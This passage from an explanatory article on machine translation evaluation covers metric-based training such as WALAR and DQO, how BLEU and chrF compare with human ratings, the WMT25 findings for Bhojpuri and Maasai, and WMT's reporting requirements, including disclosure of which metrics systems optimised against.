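With only the language check, xCOMET rose by five points even though the translations were still more than a quarter longer than the references. spBLEU fell by three points, which was a better sign of the problem, so the researchers used it to set the weight on *F* to 20. On validation data, raising that weight from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and xCOMET both got slightly worse. The researchers explain that training had optimised towards learned metrics, so their scores might be inflated.

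Over 1,414 language directions, WALAR raised spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5 and xCOMET from 65.0 to 71.3. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to the reference, rose from 57 to 67. People compared the old and new translations in two directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the new one in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The translations therefore improved in both directions tested, but two directions out of 1,414 are too few to show whether the improvement was as large everywhere as the scores suggest.

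An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* offers further favourable evidence. It describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a model on preferences between translations, using a QE model in place of human judgements. Its developers report improvements on both automatic metrics and human evaluation, including in languages they left out of this training.

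### What BLEU and chrF are still for

By 2024, BLEU and chrF were among the weakest metrics for ranking finished systems. In the comparison by Freitag and colleagues, the best metric had an average agreement of 0.725 with human ratings, chrF 0.608 and BLEU 0.589. A baseline trained to predict quality from the source alone, which gives every translation of a sentence the same score, got 0.513. BLEU beat that baseline by about a third as much as the best metric did.

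String-overlap metrics are still used where learned metrics are untested. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the WMT25 organisers used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the other metrics worked in those languages. Among the 18 machine systems that people rated, the rank correlation between chrF++ and the human ratings was about 0.83 for Bhojpuri but only 0.28 for Maasai.

Maasai was a poor test of any metric. No system scored above 10 out of 100, many produced Swahili instead, and the raters barely agreed (their correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri). Still, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini, which the raters scored highest, eighth. Nothing suggests that anyone had selected translations by chrF++, so a lexical metric can rank systems badly even when it wasn't used for selection. For a low-resource language, a small human evaluation is more useful than choosing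 between metrics.

Elsewhere, lexical metrics have been used for smaller tasks. The WMT25 organisers used chrF between pairs of outputs to find the texts on which systems differed most, so that raters wouldn't spend time on near-identical translations. This use doesn't require chrF to measure quality. *Mending the Holes* used spBLEU to pick language directions that were neither too easy nor hopeless for training, and to cover languages that MetricX and xCOMET don't support.

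### What authors have to report

WMT's rules are the closest the field has to a common standard. Since 2026, a team must fill in a model-card questionnaire to take part. It must also submit a paper explaining how it built the system, which tools and training data it used, and where its methods differ from the usual ones. Without the 2025 questionnaire, readers could not tell which teams used MBR or QE. The organisers report the full sacreBLEU settings with chrF++ scores, as Post urged for BLEU in 2018. They treat human evaluation as the official result, which replaces the automatic ranking wherever both exist.

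The published table of entries records that a system used MBR, but still omits the metric, its version and the number of candidates. Without the metric and version, a reader can't tell which of the reported metrics are held out. The same applies to metrics used to filter training data, reward a model or choose a checkpoint. The WMT25 organisers themselves supplied this information for Shy-hunyuan-MT, and without it the gap between the system's two rankings would have been much harder to explain.
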